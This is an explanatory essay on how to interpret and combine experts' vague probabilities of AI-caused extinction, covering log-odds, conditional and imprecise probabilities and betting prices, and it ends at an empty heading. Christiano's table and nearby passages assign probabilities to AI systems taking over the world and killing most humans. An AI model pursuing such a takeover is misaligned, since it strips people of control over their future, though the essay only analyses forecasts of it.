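# How to interpret and combine vague probabilities of AI catastrophe from experts

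## What AI experts say when asked for a probability of doom

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad and as permanent. AI researchers have shared such figures for years, mostly with each other, but one reached a far larger audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied on X that Coxon was right and that people at the company sincerely believe the technology might wipe out humanity. He wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

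Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) carried the full post, in which Hubinger also conceded that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He rated the risk from present models as low, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. He was worried instead about future systems that can improve themselves.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Many people took Hubinger's reply for either a communications gaffe or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), since Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. The marketing theory is less plausible because Coxon had just quit, and "we have no plan for our central safety problem" is unlikely to attract investors. Critics also suspect the labs of inviting regulation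 that would favour the dominant firms, which is harder to dismiss on the same grounds.

Another critic, Amanda Shendruk, who writes a newsletter about data, objected to the number itself, calling it "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) that nobody has measured or calculated anything, so the figure rests on the speaker's reputation alone. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, barely treated the figure as an estimate. He read the post as a company announcing that it is building a weapon, and he attributed the motive to a quasi-religious ideology. The day after the post, the British politician Darren Jones sent a letter that cited Hubinger's comments and called for a new multinational treaty, according to the radio station Gaydio.

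Hubinger's statement changed as people repeated it. He wrote "I personally think", and his colleague Samuel Marks, who also backed Coxon, said he was posting in a personal capacity (Fortune, 2026). On PBS, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar paraphrased Hubinger's line as "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance" (transcript from the station TPT). Shendruk quoted the post correctly but then restated its deadline as 2030, about six years too early.

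The term "p(doom)" comes from the rationalist community, an online group interested in reasoning under uncertainty. It is modeled on P(A), the mathematical notation for the probability of an event A. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a May 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and several famous researchers began to warn publicly about AI. "Doom" has no fixed meaning. As Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some speakers mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control.

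### The forms an answer can take

The answers differ in form as well as in size. Six examples, in order of date:

- In July 2023 Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, said 10 to 90%.
- In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won the Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, gave a "10% to 20%" chance of extinction within three decades, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*.
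- On 17 September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", as Windows Central reported.
- In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, would say only that the probability was greater than zero, and big enough to take seriously.
- In September 2026 Hubinger said more than 10%.
- In October 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said 5 to 50%.

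A ranged statement gives an interval or a single bound. Some people avoid numbers altogether. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Before Hinton gave any percentages, he said in an interview that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable" and that this was all he would say (*Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* has the transcript).

These forms of answer differ greatly in how many probabilities they rule out. Amodei's 25%, taken at face value, rules out every other number. Altman's answer rules out only zero, and Hubinger's is consistent with both 11% and 95%.

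The same expert's estimate can also appear as a point, a range or an upper bound, depending on who reports it. On 9 September 2026, one Axios article reported that Elon Musk put the risk "as high as 20%", an upper bound, while Scribner's article on the same site gave a point estimate of around 20%. A week later, Shendruk listed him at 10 to 30%. Amodei's estimate was 25% in one of the two Axios articles and 10 to 25% in the other. P(doom) figures taken from secondary lists therefore partly reflect the habits of the people who compiled them.

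### Hinton's guesses

Hinton has given several of these answers, repeatedly qualifying them. On 9 September 2026, the BBC programme Newsnight asked him about Hubinger's figure. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he said, according to the text in The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026). He immediately added, "But nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate," because humanity has never before made beings that may soon be smarter than itself. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quoted the first remark and omitted the second. The News International printed both, but its summary wrongly said he endorsed "over" 10%.

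A month earlier, he had told CNN more bluntly that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Scribner, though his own guess was 10 to 20%. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that at another event he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years and added that "these numbers are all just gut feelings".

Yet Hinton doesn't think all guesses are equally good. In the Newsnight interview, he also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). Even if nobody knows how to estimate the risk, 1% might be silly because it implies 99% confidence that all will be well, and nobody has the evidence to be so confident. This is a reason to avoid very low numbers, but not to choose 10% over 5% or 40%.

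In October, Hinton gave a different account of what his number is for. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that it came from neither science nor research. Hinton replied in the Guardian that he was not predicting anything and wanted to get across that something extremely serious might really happen. He said that if somebody tells you a car has a 10% chance of rolling over, you don't get in (凤凰网, *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, 2026). So Hinton has described his number as a reasonable estimate, a gut feeling and a way to make people take a risk seriously.

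### Credence, odds and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in an event is as confident of it as of drawing a red ball, blindfolded, from an urn with ten red balls and ninety white ones. A frequency is a proportion of cases, such as the share of flights that crash. The two are easy to confuse because they follow the same arithmetic. For example, Windows Central observed that Amodei's 25% implies a 75% chance that things do not go so badly, which would be true whether the 25% was a credence or a frequency.

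Shendruk's complaint is right about frequencies, since aviation has a century of safety records and there are no such records for human extinction. But people say "I personally think" to report a credence, which doesn't require a series of cases. A juror can be 90% sure that the defendant committed a crime that happened only once. Shendruk's complaint does show that informed people have no data on past cases to bring their credences together. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy can therefore say 99.99% while LeCun thinks nuclear war is a much more likely disaster.

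Odds express a probability p as p/(1−p), the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1/99 ≈ 0.01 | −4.6 |
| 10% | 1/9 ≈ 0.11 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | +2.2 |

Log-odds are useful because evidence of a given strength always shifts them by the same amount. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. Suppose a person at 10% learns something nine times as probable in a world headed for doom as in a safe one. Their odds go from 1/9 to 1, or 50%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength takes the odds to 9, or 90%. Each piece raises the log-odds by 2.2, since multiplying odds is the same as adding logarithms.

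Raising a probability from 1% to 10% takes evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 11. Raising it from 10% to 50% takes slightly weaker evidence, a factor of 9, even though the increase is 40 percentage points rather than nine. By this measure, Hinton's 10% is further from an estimate of 1% than from one of 50%.

The log-odds scale also shows how wide a range is. Leike's 10 to 90% spans 4.4 units of log-odds, and Hinton's 10 to 20% spans 0.8. Hubinger's "more than 10%" starts at −2.2 and has no upper limit, while Altman's "greater than zero" covers the whole scale. The choice of scale affects averages too. The ordinary average of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives about 9%.

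Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply. If they give 10% to each of a hundred events, about ten should occur. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, which is hard to do for p(doom) because nobody would be left to check the forecasts if humanity were gone. And if humanity is still around in September 2036, that won't show that Hubinger was wrong, because a risk of 10% or even 40% leaves survival the more likely outcome.

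The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, contrasts this with the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who made experts' forecasts checkable by tying them to an objective measure and a deadline. Harford remarks that "Set a deadline and wait" is not wholly satisfactory when the prediction is that everyone will die. Tetlock is now part of a project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, starting from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. People can observe whether those disasters happen, and the forecasters' track record might be informative about the larger risks.

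The project's forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These numbers conflict with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for AI killing everybody by 2036, because any future in which that happens is also one in which AI has killed a billion people by 2050. Hubinger's figure is even higher than the 8.5% that the same forecasters give to a catastrophe from any cause by 2050. At least one side is badly off, but the comparison doesn't show which. A good record on small disasters would support the forecasters' AI estimates only if skill at forecasting small disasters carries over to extinction.

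### What a range might report

Harford asks what a sensible estimate would even look like. For ranged statements there is a prior difficulty, which is to know what the speaker is reporting. Take "10 to 90%". There are three candidate readings:

1. The speaker holds a whole set of probabilities at once, and no single number describes their belief correctly.
2. The speaker holds one number, or nearly one, and gives it roughly.
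3. The speaker is expressing an attitude, for instance that the risk is serious and that nobody should be confident either way.

People close to the debate already disagree along these lines. Axios observes that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced the figure before takeoff. Hinton's remark about the car fits the view that p(doom) expresses an attitude. Critics who think it signals membership in a worried in-group hold a less flattering version of that view.

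For some purposes the choice hardly matters. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. If 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, the expected number of lives saved is the same whether the risk starts at 10% or 60%, because the calculation uses only the change in probability and the world's population.

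Averaging, however, needs a usable number from every speaker. Shendruk thinks it is pointless, because combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. Someone who disagrees and wants to average Leike's 10 to 90%, Hubinger's more than 10% and Amodei's 25% still has to decide which numbers to use for Leike and Hubinger. The three men were also not talking about quite the same event.

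| How to read the two ranged statements | Average of the three |
| --- | --- |
| Sets of probabilities; average the lower ends and the upper ends separately | 15% to 72% |
| Rough single numbers; 50% for Leike and 15% for Hubinger | 30% |
| Rough single numbers; 50% for Leike and 55% for Hubinger, the midpoint between 10% and 100% | 43% |
| Attitudes; leave both out | 25% |

Hubinger's estimate accounts for much of the difference between the rows. He gave no upper bound, so anyone computing the average has to choose one, pick a single number for him, or leave him out.

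## Which event, which date and which conditions

Amodei gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", while Hubinger put the chance that every human dies within a decade at "more than 10%". One person could hold both beliefs, for instance by giving 12% to extinction by 2036 and 13% to all the other ways things could go very badly. Axios nonetheless listed Amodei's figure alongside Hinton's estimate for extinction.

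Two people can give different probabilities of AI catastrophe without disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. They may have different outcomes or deadlines in mind, or assume different things about what happens first, such as whether anyone builds superintelligence. One may also have adjusted their figure towards other people's opinions while the other has not.

### Christiano's breakdown

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later led research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave several numbers in answer to the question of how likely a really bad outcome is.

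| Event | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| AI systems built by humans take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build does | 7% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | 46% |

He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world and neither share human values nor care much about helping people. He gave 22% to takeover but only 11% to mass death from one, because he thought a takeover might well leave most people alive. The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without one, and 15% for other permanent failures, such as a lasting dystopia.

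A journalist who wanted Christiano's p(doom) could defend any of 11%, 15%, 20%, 22% and 46%. The highest is about four times the lowest because the definitions differ, and none of them is for the question Hubinger answered. When Christiano writes about "most humans" dying, he means more than half. The ten-year period in his estimates for those deaths and for a ruined future starts when somebody builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Fixing the definitions would still leave some vagueness, because he warned that his answer to a single question might be 33%, 50% or 66% depending on the day, and that readers should treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures".

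### The outcome and the date

In August 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A LessWrong commenter who thought these numbers didn't fit together well had a p(doom) of 60% and put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 10%. The two nearly agree about extinction by 2050, even though the commenter's p(doom) is five times as high. They disagree about the rest of what counts as doom, meaning later extinction and disasters that leave people alive, which Buterin gives at most about 3 percentage points and the commenter gives 50.

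In a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk, AI experts' forecasts depended heavily on the threshold and even more on the date. The median expert gave a 12% chance that by 2100 AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Almost the same group gave a median of 3% for extinction, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000. For the 10% threshold, the median was only 0.35% when the date was 2030.

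Some people define doom more narrowly than most listeners would expect. One LessWrong contributor has met people who think AI might well kill 99.999% of humanity but expect it to keep a few thousand people for science, and who therefore report a p(doom) of about zero. Killing exactly 99.999% would leave about 80,000 people, so the tournament wouldn't have counted this as extinction either.

A careful definition can also exclude outcomes that other people fear most. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger over the next century. The project defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left a billion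 people alive and prosperous would not qualify, though Christiano would include it in his 46%.

At the other extreme, experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. "Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms, so this claim differs from Hubinger's in more than its deadline.

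If one event entails another, the first can't be more probable than the second. Extinction by 2036 entails that things go really badly, so a difference in definitions could explain why Amodei's number is higher than Hubinger's. When one speaker gives the narrower event a higher probability than another gives the broader event, definitions can't explain the gap, and the two really disagree.

### Conditional on superintelligence

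Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave one of the highest recent figures. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) wrote that there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, and added that he was not claiming precision. Read alone, this estimate also covers futures in which nobody builds such a system. In a post on X later that month, he gave 50% as the probability if somebody does build one.

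The law of total probability connects the two versions. Write S for "somebody builds superintelligence" and read the vertical bar as "given":

P(doom) = P(doom | S) × P(S) + P(doom | not S) × P(not S)

If superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving, Irving's 50% contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% to the overall probability of doom. If weaker AI could also cause doom, with a probability of 2% in the worlds without superintelligence, that adds 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%, for a total of about 31%. Two people with exactly these beliefs could therefore answer "50%" and "31%" because one assumes that superintelligence arrives and the other includes the chance that it doesn't.

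For Irving, the correction depends on the deadline. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, an interview with Tom Reed, he expected superintelligence within roughly two to three years but allowed that it might take 10 to 20. If he is 95% sure that it will arrive eventually, his unconditional figure is at least 47.5%, which is close to 50%. His chance of superintelligence within the next decade must be lower than his chance of it ever arriving, and some of the deaths might come after the decade ends.

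Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, described a similar calculation in 2023. He put the chance of AI matching human abilities within ten years at 50%, and the chance of AI or people turning the technology against humanity on a large scale at more than 50%. If the second figure assumes the first event, multiplying the two gives more than 25%. Bengio's answer was about 20%, so something else in his reasoning must have lowered it.

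Some probabilities are conditional on what people do. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, expect extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, but think a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent it. Anyone who shares both views has a high probability of extinction conditional on superintelligence being built that way, and an unconditional probability that depends on how likely they think such a response is. The experts in the MIT study assumed no additional measures against AI risks. Assuming pragmatic mitigations instead reduced the number of risks above 10% from 18 to 5, according to a press text about the study, *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*.

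### What the expert panel's medians imply

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has the best recent data that separate outcome, date and condition. For the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

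Respondents answered for two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. If progress is rapid, by then it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

| Progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These numbers all concern the same kind of catastrophe, but the largest is 125 times the smallest. When the threshold was lower, the same panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

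Experts disagreed about which catastrophes should count as caused by AI. Conditional on rapid progress, the median probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Those who attributed more argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others considered the non-AI risks substantial too.

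Combining the two rows into one overall probability with the law of total probability requires the chance of rapid progress. In the panel's first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality in 2030. This is a forecast of how panelists will vote, which can differ from the chance of rapid progress. An expert who is certain that progress will be middling, and that 23% of colleagues will call it rapid, gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody calls it rapid. The institute changed its wording after a reader pointed this out. In a more recent wave, described in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the institute asked directly when the rapid scenario would arrive, which is closer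 to what the calculation needs.

Combining the medians for 2100 gives 3.8% if rapid progress has a 23% chance and slow progress 77%, but 8.4% if rapid progress has an 80% chance. Actual progress could also fall between the two scenarios.

Even a correct weight would give only an approximate answer, because a mixture of medians is generally not the median of the mixtures. Here are three invented experts whose medians match the panel's for 2100:

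| Expert | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Chance of rapid | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1% | 10% | 80% | 8.2% |
| B | 2% | 5% | 20% | 2.6% |
| C | 4% | 40% | 50% | 22% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 50% | 8.2% |

Mixing the medians gives 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%, but the median expert's overall risk is 8.2%. The error arises because the medians in different columns belong to different people. To avoid it, the institute would have to calculate each expert's overall risk and then take the median.

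If every expert thinks rapid progress is at least as dangerous as slow progress, with intermediate progress somewhere between them, then each expert's overall figure lies between their answers for slow and rapid progress. The panel's median overall risk must therefore lie between the medians for those two answers, which are 2% and 10% by 2100, and 1% and 5% by 2050.

Hubinger's probability estimate for extinction by 2036 is higher than even the top of the range for 2050, so no choice of weights can reconcile his estimate with the median expert's.

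### Before and after deferring

Hinton has given two different figures for what looks like the same risk. In a question-and-answer session in April 2024, he said, "I actually think the risk is more than 50%". His figure was 10 to 20% once he took other people's opinions into account. The higher figure is his independent impression, based on his own reasoning alone, and the lower one is his all-things-considered view.

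Moving from 50% to 15% divides the odds by almost six, so Hinton treated the fact that others are less worried as fairly strong evidence. That is reasonable if he thinks their judgement is about as good as his own. But most of his listeners have heard only the lower figure, and they could easily mistake it for the conclusion he reached from his own study of the technology.

The pair can be harder to interpret when quoted. Bensinger and colleagues quote the "more than 50%" alongside Hinton's remark that, if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. Those two statements also differ in outcome, deadline and audience, so a reader can't infer from the gap between them how much he deferred.

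Which kind of answer is better depends on its purpose. Someone deciding what to do should want an all-things-considered view, but averaging many such views can count shared opinions twice.

### Probabilities that depend on human choices

Some people think it is misguided to ask how likely AI is to destroy humanity, because that depends on what humans do. Some of them say it makes no sense to assign a probability to something you can influence. Others accept that the probability is meaningful but think stating it is fatalistic.

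The LessWrong contributor who met the near-zero doomers uses marriage to illustrate the second case. Telling your spouse that you see an 8% chance of divorce within five years may well raise the chance. Similarly, a head of state who predicts that rival countries will never slow down is signalling an intention not to slow down either. Conversely, someone who gives a low p(doom) because they trust humanity to stop in time will sound as if they see no reason to stop.

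Other LessWrong users replied that people can predict their own behaviour. Because nobody else was in the room, one was almost certain not to say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute, though nothing prevented it. This seems enough to answer the claim that such probabilities are meaningless. The critic agreed that such predictions are possible but pointed out that the near-certainty comes from a choice already made. A different choice would have made a different prediction correct.

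Another user estimated that the best and worst things they could do with their life differ by less than 0.01 percentage points of p(doom), so they have little influence on the outcome. Nearly everybody can assume the same, though some object that people who reason alike also tend to act alike, so their choices matter together. The assumption is least accurate for people whose estimates make the news, such as Amodei, whose 25% is partly a forecast of his own conduct. Irving thinks that fewer than ten people, including the chief executives of the labs and a few national leaders, could slow the race if they agreed to.

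A person can also forecast defeat and still try to win, as one commenter said of a school football captain facing professionals. But the forecast alone doesn't show what the captain thinks would improve the odds. Conditional probabilities can show this. Christiano's 15% for a takeover by AI that humans build accounted for realistic efforts to prevent one, and he put the probability at about 50% without any such efforts. The difference of 35 percentage points roughly measures how much he expected those efforts to reduce the risk.

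These conditions are easy to misread. Another user told Christiano that their own figure was above 95% if AI governance was absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano at first took the gap between this and his 50% as a disagreement about how hard alignment is. The other user then explained that they meant a scenario in which whatever measures people tried would turn out to be insufficient for the actual danger. Under that condition, a bad outcome follows almost by definition. Christiano also doubted that "no effort" describes a coherent scenario.

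### Ranges over definitions

A range can hide any of these differences. Aaronson said his "5 to 50%" depended on the definition of doom, and he was including all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. He may well have a single probability for each definition, perhaps 5% for the strictest and 50% for the loosest. The midpoint of his range, 27.5%, need not be his probability of doom under any definition.

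Hubinger's range is different because he named the outcome and the deadline, so "more than 10%" doesn't leave open what he means by doom. Leike's "10 to 90%" could reflect different definitions, uncertainty about a specific event, or both. Asking him about one event, with one date and one set of conditions, would help settle this. If he gives a single number, the range came from the definitions, but if he still says 10 to 90%, it describes his beliefs about that event.

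## A range as a set of probabilities

If Leike settled on one event, one date and one set of conditions and still answered "10 to 90%", he might hold a belief that no single number can describe. Many philosophers and statisticians think people can have such beliefs, and some think people ought to have them when evidence is thin. They represent these beliefs with a set of probabilities, called a credal set.

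A probability function p gives every event a number between 0 and 1 and obeys the usual rules, so that p(doom) and p(no doom) add up to 1. A credal set P contains one or more such functions, which together represent one person's beliefs. The lower and upper probabilities of an event X are the ends of the range of numbers that these functions give it:

lower P(X) = inf {p(X) : p in P}

upper P(X) = sup {p(X) : p in P}

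Here "inf" and "sup" mean the smallest and largest values, or the limits the values approach if there is no smallest or largest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member has a precise opinion about everything and the whole committee represents the person.

The upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. Hinton's range of 10 to 20% for doom therefore implies a range of 80 to 90% for survival, and a range of 10 to 90% for doom implies the same range for survival.

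When the person learns something, each committee member applies Bayes' rule separately. Evidence that moves one member from 10% to 50% moves the member at 90% to about 99%. The range shrinks from 80 percentage points to 49, but its width in log-odds is still 4.4.

A range for one event leaves out much of what the set contains. In *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, the statistician Peter Walley (1999) imagines someone who thinks a football team is no more likely to win than not, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. The probability functions that fit these judgements give 33 to 50% for a win, 25 to 50% for a draw and 0 to 33% for a loss. But those three ranges also allow a 33% chance of a win with a 50% chance of a draw, which contradicts the second judgement. Similarly, every member of Leike's committee might think doom is more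 likely if somebody builds superintelligence than if nobody does, but the range "10 to 90%" would not show this.

### Buying and selling prices

Walley defined lower and upper probabilities by the bets a person would accept. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if X happens and nothing otherwise. The lower probability of X is the highest price below which the person would always buy the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price above which they would always sell it. Miranda points out in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* that the definition doesn't specify whether the person would trade at exactly those prices. Someone with a lower probability of 10% will pay 9.9 cents for the ticket, but may or may not pay 10.

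The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti's older betting theory allowed only one price. He assumed that anyone who won't buy a ticket at some price must be willing to sell it at that price, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*. The statistician C. A. B. Smith questioned this in 1961, and Walley based his theory on the idea that a person may refuse to do either.

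Nobody could collect on a ticket that pays if humanity goes extinct, so the table uses a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe the speaker has in mind does not happen. It shows how five speakers would trade this ticket, assuming that each speaker's statement describes a credal set exactly.

| Statement | Buys below | Sells above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leike, 10 to 90% | $10 | $90 |
| Hinton, 10 to 20% | $80 | $90 |
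| Amodei, 25% | $75 | $75 |
| Hubinger, more than 10% | never buys | $90 |
| Altman, more than zero | never buys | $100 |

Leike would have to refuse both to buy the ticket at $15 and to sell one for $85. That much indecision is remarkable but possible. Hubinger's row is much harder to believe, because it implies he would refuse to pay even a cent for a ticket that pays $100 if humanity survives. More plausibly, "more than 10%" describes only part of what he believes. It commits him to selling survival tickets above $90 but leaves open at what price he would buy them. Walley thought most models of belief were incomplete in this way.

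The prices match probabilities only if the person neither likes nor dislikes risk and every dollar is worth the same to them. This is roughly true for small sums but less obviously true for bets about the end of the world, since someone who expects to die in ten years may prefer to have the money now. So the tickets are better for explaining what a range means than for measuring anyone's beliefs.

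Some combinations of prices are irrational. A person who would pay $60 for a $100 ticket on doom and $50 for one on survival would pay $110 in total for a guaranteed $100. Walley calls prices "coherent" if they avoid such losses and some subtler inconsistencies. A theorem shows that buying prices are coherent exactly when there is a set of probability functions, like the committee, whose lowest value for each bet is that bet's price. More than one set can produce the same prices, whereas a complete list of de Finetti's fair prices determines a single probability function.

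### The fair coin and the unknown coin

An example with two coins shows why someone might need two prices. You know the first coin is fair, and you have watched it land heads about half the time in a hundred tosses. The second has an unknown bias, and you have never seen anyone toss it. Most people would say the probability of heads is 50% for both.

The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence (how far it favours one side) from its weight (how much of it there is). The balance is even for both coins, but we have much more evidence about the fair one. A credal set can represent this difference by assigning heads exactly 50% for the fair coin and the whole range from 0 to 100% for the unknown one.

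This difference can affect choices. Suppose you would rather bet on the fair coin than on the unknown coin, whether you are betting on heads or tails. If you had a single probability for each event and maximised your expected winnings, you would have to consider the unknown coin's heads and tails each less than 50% likely, which is impossible because their probabilities must add up to 100%. A credal set with a cautious decision rule allows these choices. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described similar choices with urns in 1961, and many people make them in experiments, although some later studies suggest the pattern is less common than researchers used to think.

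A single probability can reflect the weight of evidence through its resilience, meaning how little it would change given new evidence. Seeing the fair coin land heads barely changes your credence that it will land heads on the next flip. If you started out thinking every bias of the unknown coin equally probable, seeing one head would raise your credence in another head from 50% to 67%. But resilience alone gives an expected-utility maximiser no reason to prefer betting on the fair coin, because both credences are 50% at the time of the bet.

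A range can be wide because evidence is scarce or because it conflicts, so width alone doesn't show how much evidence there is. If one witness tells you that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness tells you that it favours tails, you have plenty of evidence but may still have a wide range. An AI researcher's wide range could likewise come from strong arguments on both sides.

P(doom) seems closer to the unknown coin than to the fair one, and Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate suggests the same. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1985 that people may decline to give a number because of "a very clear and cool judgement" that any particular number would be arbitrary, rather than because they are unclear about their own beliefs (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). Other philosophers deny that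 declining to give a number is ever a rational response to weak evidence.

### Other beliefs that produce a range

People can also say "10 to 90%" when they have a second-order probability, which is a probability distribution over what the right probability is. Say Leike is 50% confident that the right number is 10% and 50% confident that it is 90%. For a single bet he should simply take the mean:

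0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50%

His fair price for a $100 ticket is $50, the same as if he had said "50%". If he were 80% confident in the lower number, the mean would be 26%. A credal set has no such weights, so it has no mean, and a person who uses one still has two prices for a single bet. Someone who acts on the mean also can't justify preferring the fair coin.

The spread of a second-order distribution matters for repeated bets. If a coin lands heads either 10% or 90% of the time, and you think these are equally likely, the chance of two heads in a row is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 41%. For a fair coin, it is 25%. Spread also affects how quickly a person should learn from evidence. But extinction happens at most once, so a bet on it depends only on the mean.

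A confidence interval is different again. When a pollster reports support of 42%, plus or minus three points, the interval estimates the true share of voters, and the pollster's method captures that share in, say, 95% of samples. Asking every voter would replace the interval with one number. Leike's range has no such share to estimate, because there is no population of humanities to sample. He could be thinking of some underlying physical chance of catastrophe, but if he has degrees of confidence about its value, he again has a second-order probability with a mean.

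A set of probabilities is easily confused with other things, and the confusion that causes the most trouble is with a single credence that someone reports coarsely. Levi (2000), in *Imprecise and indeterminate probabilities*, distinguishes people who have a determinate probability but can state it only imprecisely from people whose judgement is indeterminate. Elsewhere Levi describes the first kind of belief as a black box with one correct probability function inside. With the second kind, the person may legitimately use any function in the set to evaluate their options.

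The philosopher Aidan Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, illustrates the coarse report by giving readers five seconds to say how likely 1,000 fair coin tosses are to produce 425 heads. Even readers who know the formula might answer "less than 1%", when the correct answer is about one in three million. Their range is wide only because they had no time to calculate. Lyon compares a determinate credence to a marble, which has a precise mass even if the scales are poor, and an indeterminate one to a cloud, which has no exact mass even if the scales are perfect.

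For most beliefs, the ends of the range are unclear. In one of Lyon's examples, an urn holds 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a blue ball ranges from 0 to 70%. If you are told only that "about 30" are black, the upper end is no longer exactly 70%. Leike's range probably has unclear ends too, since he would hardly insist that 10% is reasonable and 9% is not.

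To model unclear endpoints, Lyon lets each probability function belong to the set to some degree between 0 and 1. For his own belief about rain, he draws a smooth curve that peaks at 80%. The curve's height at 70% shows the degree to which 70% belongs to his credence, not how confident he is that 70% is correct. Lyon therefore insists that the curve isn't a second-order distribution, although it looks just like one. He regards single numbers, intervals and these curves as imperfect models of a vague belief, so on his view "10 to 90%" can be a good model of Leike's belief even if the true edges are blurred. Mahtani, in *Vagueness and imprecise credence*, instead attributes the vagueness to the word "credence", and offers this as an alternative to credal sets.

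### Whether to pay for a precaution

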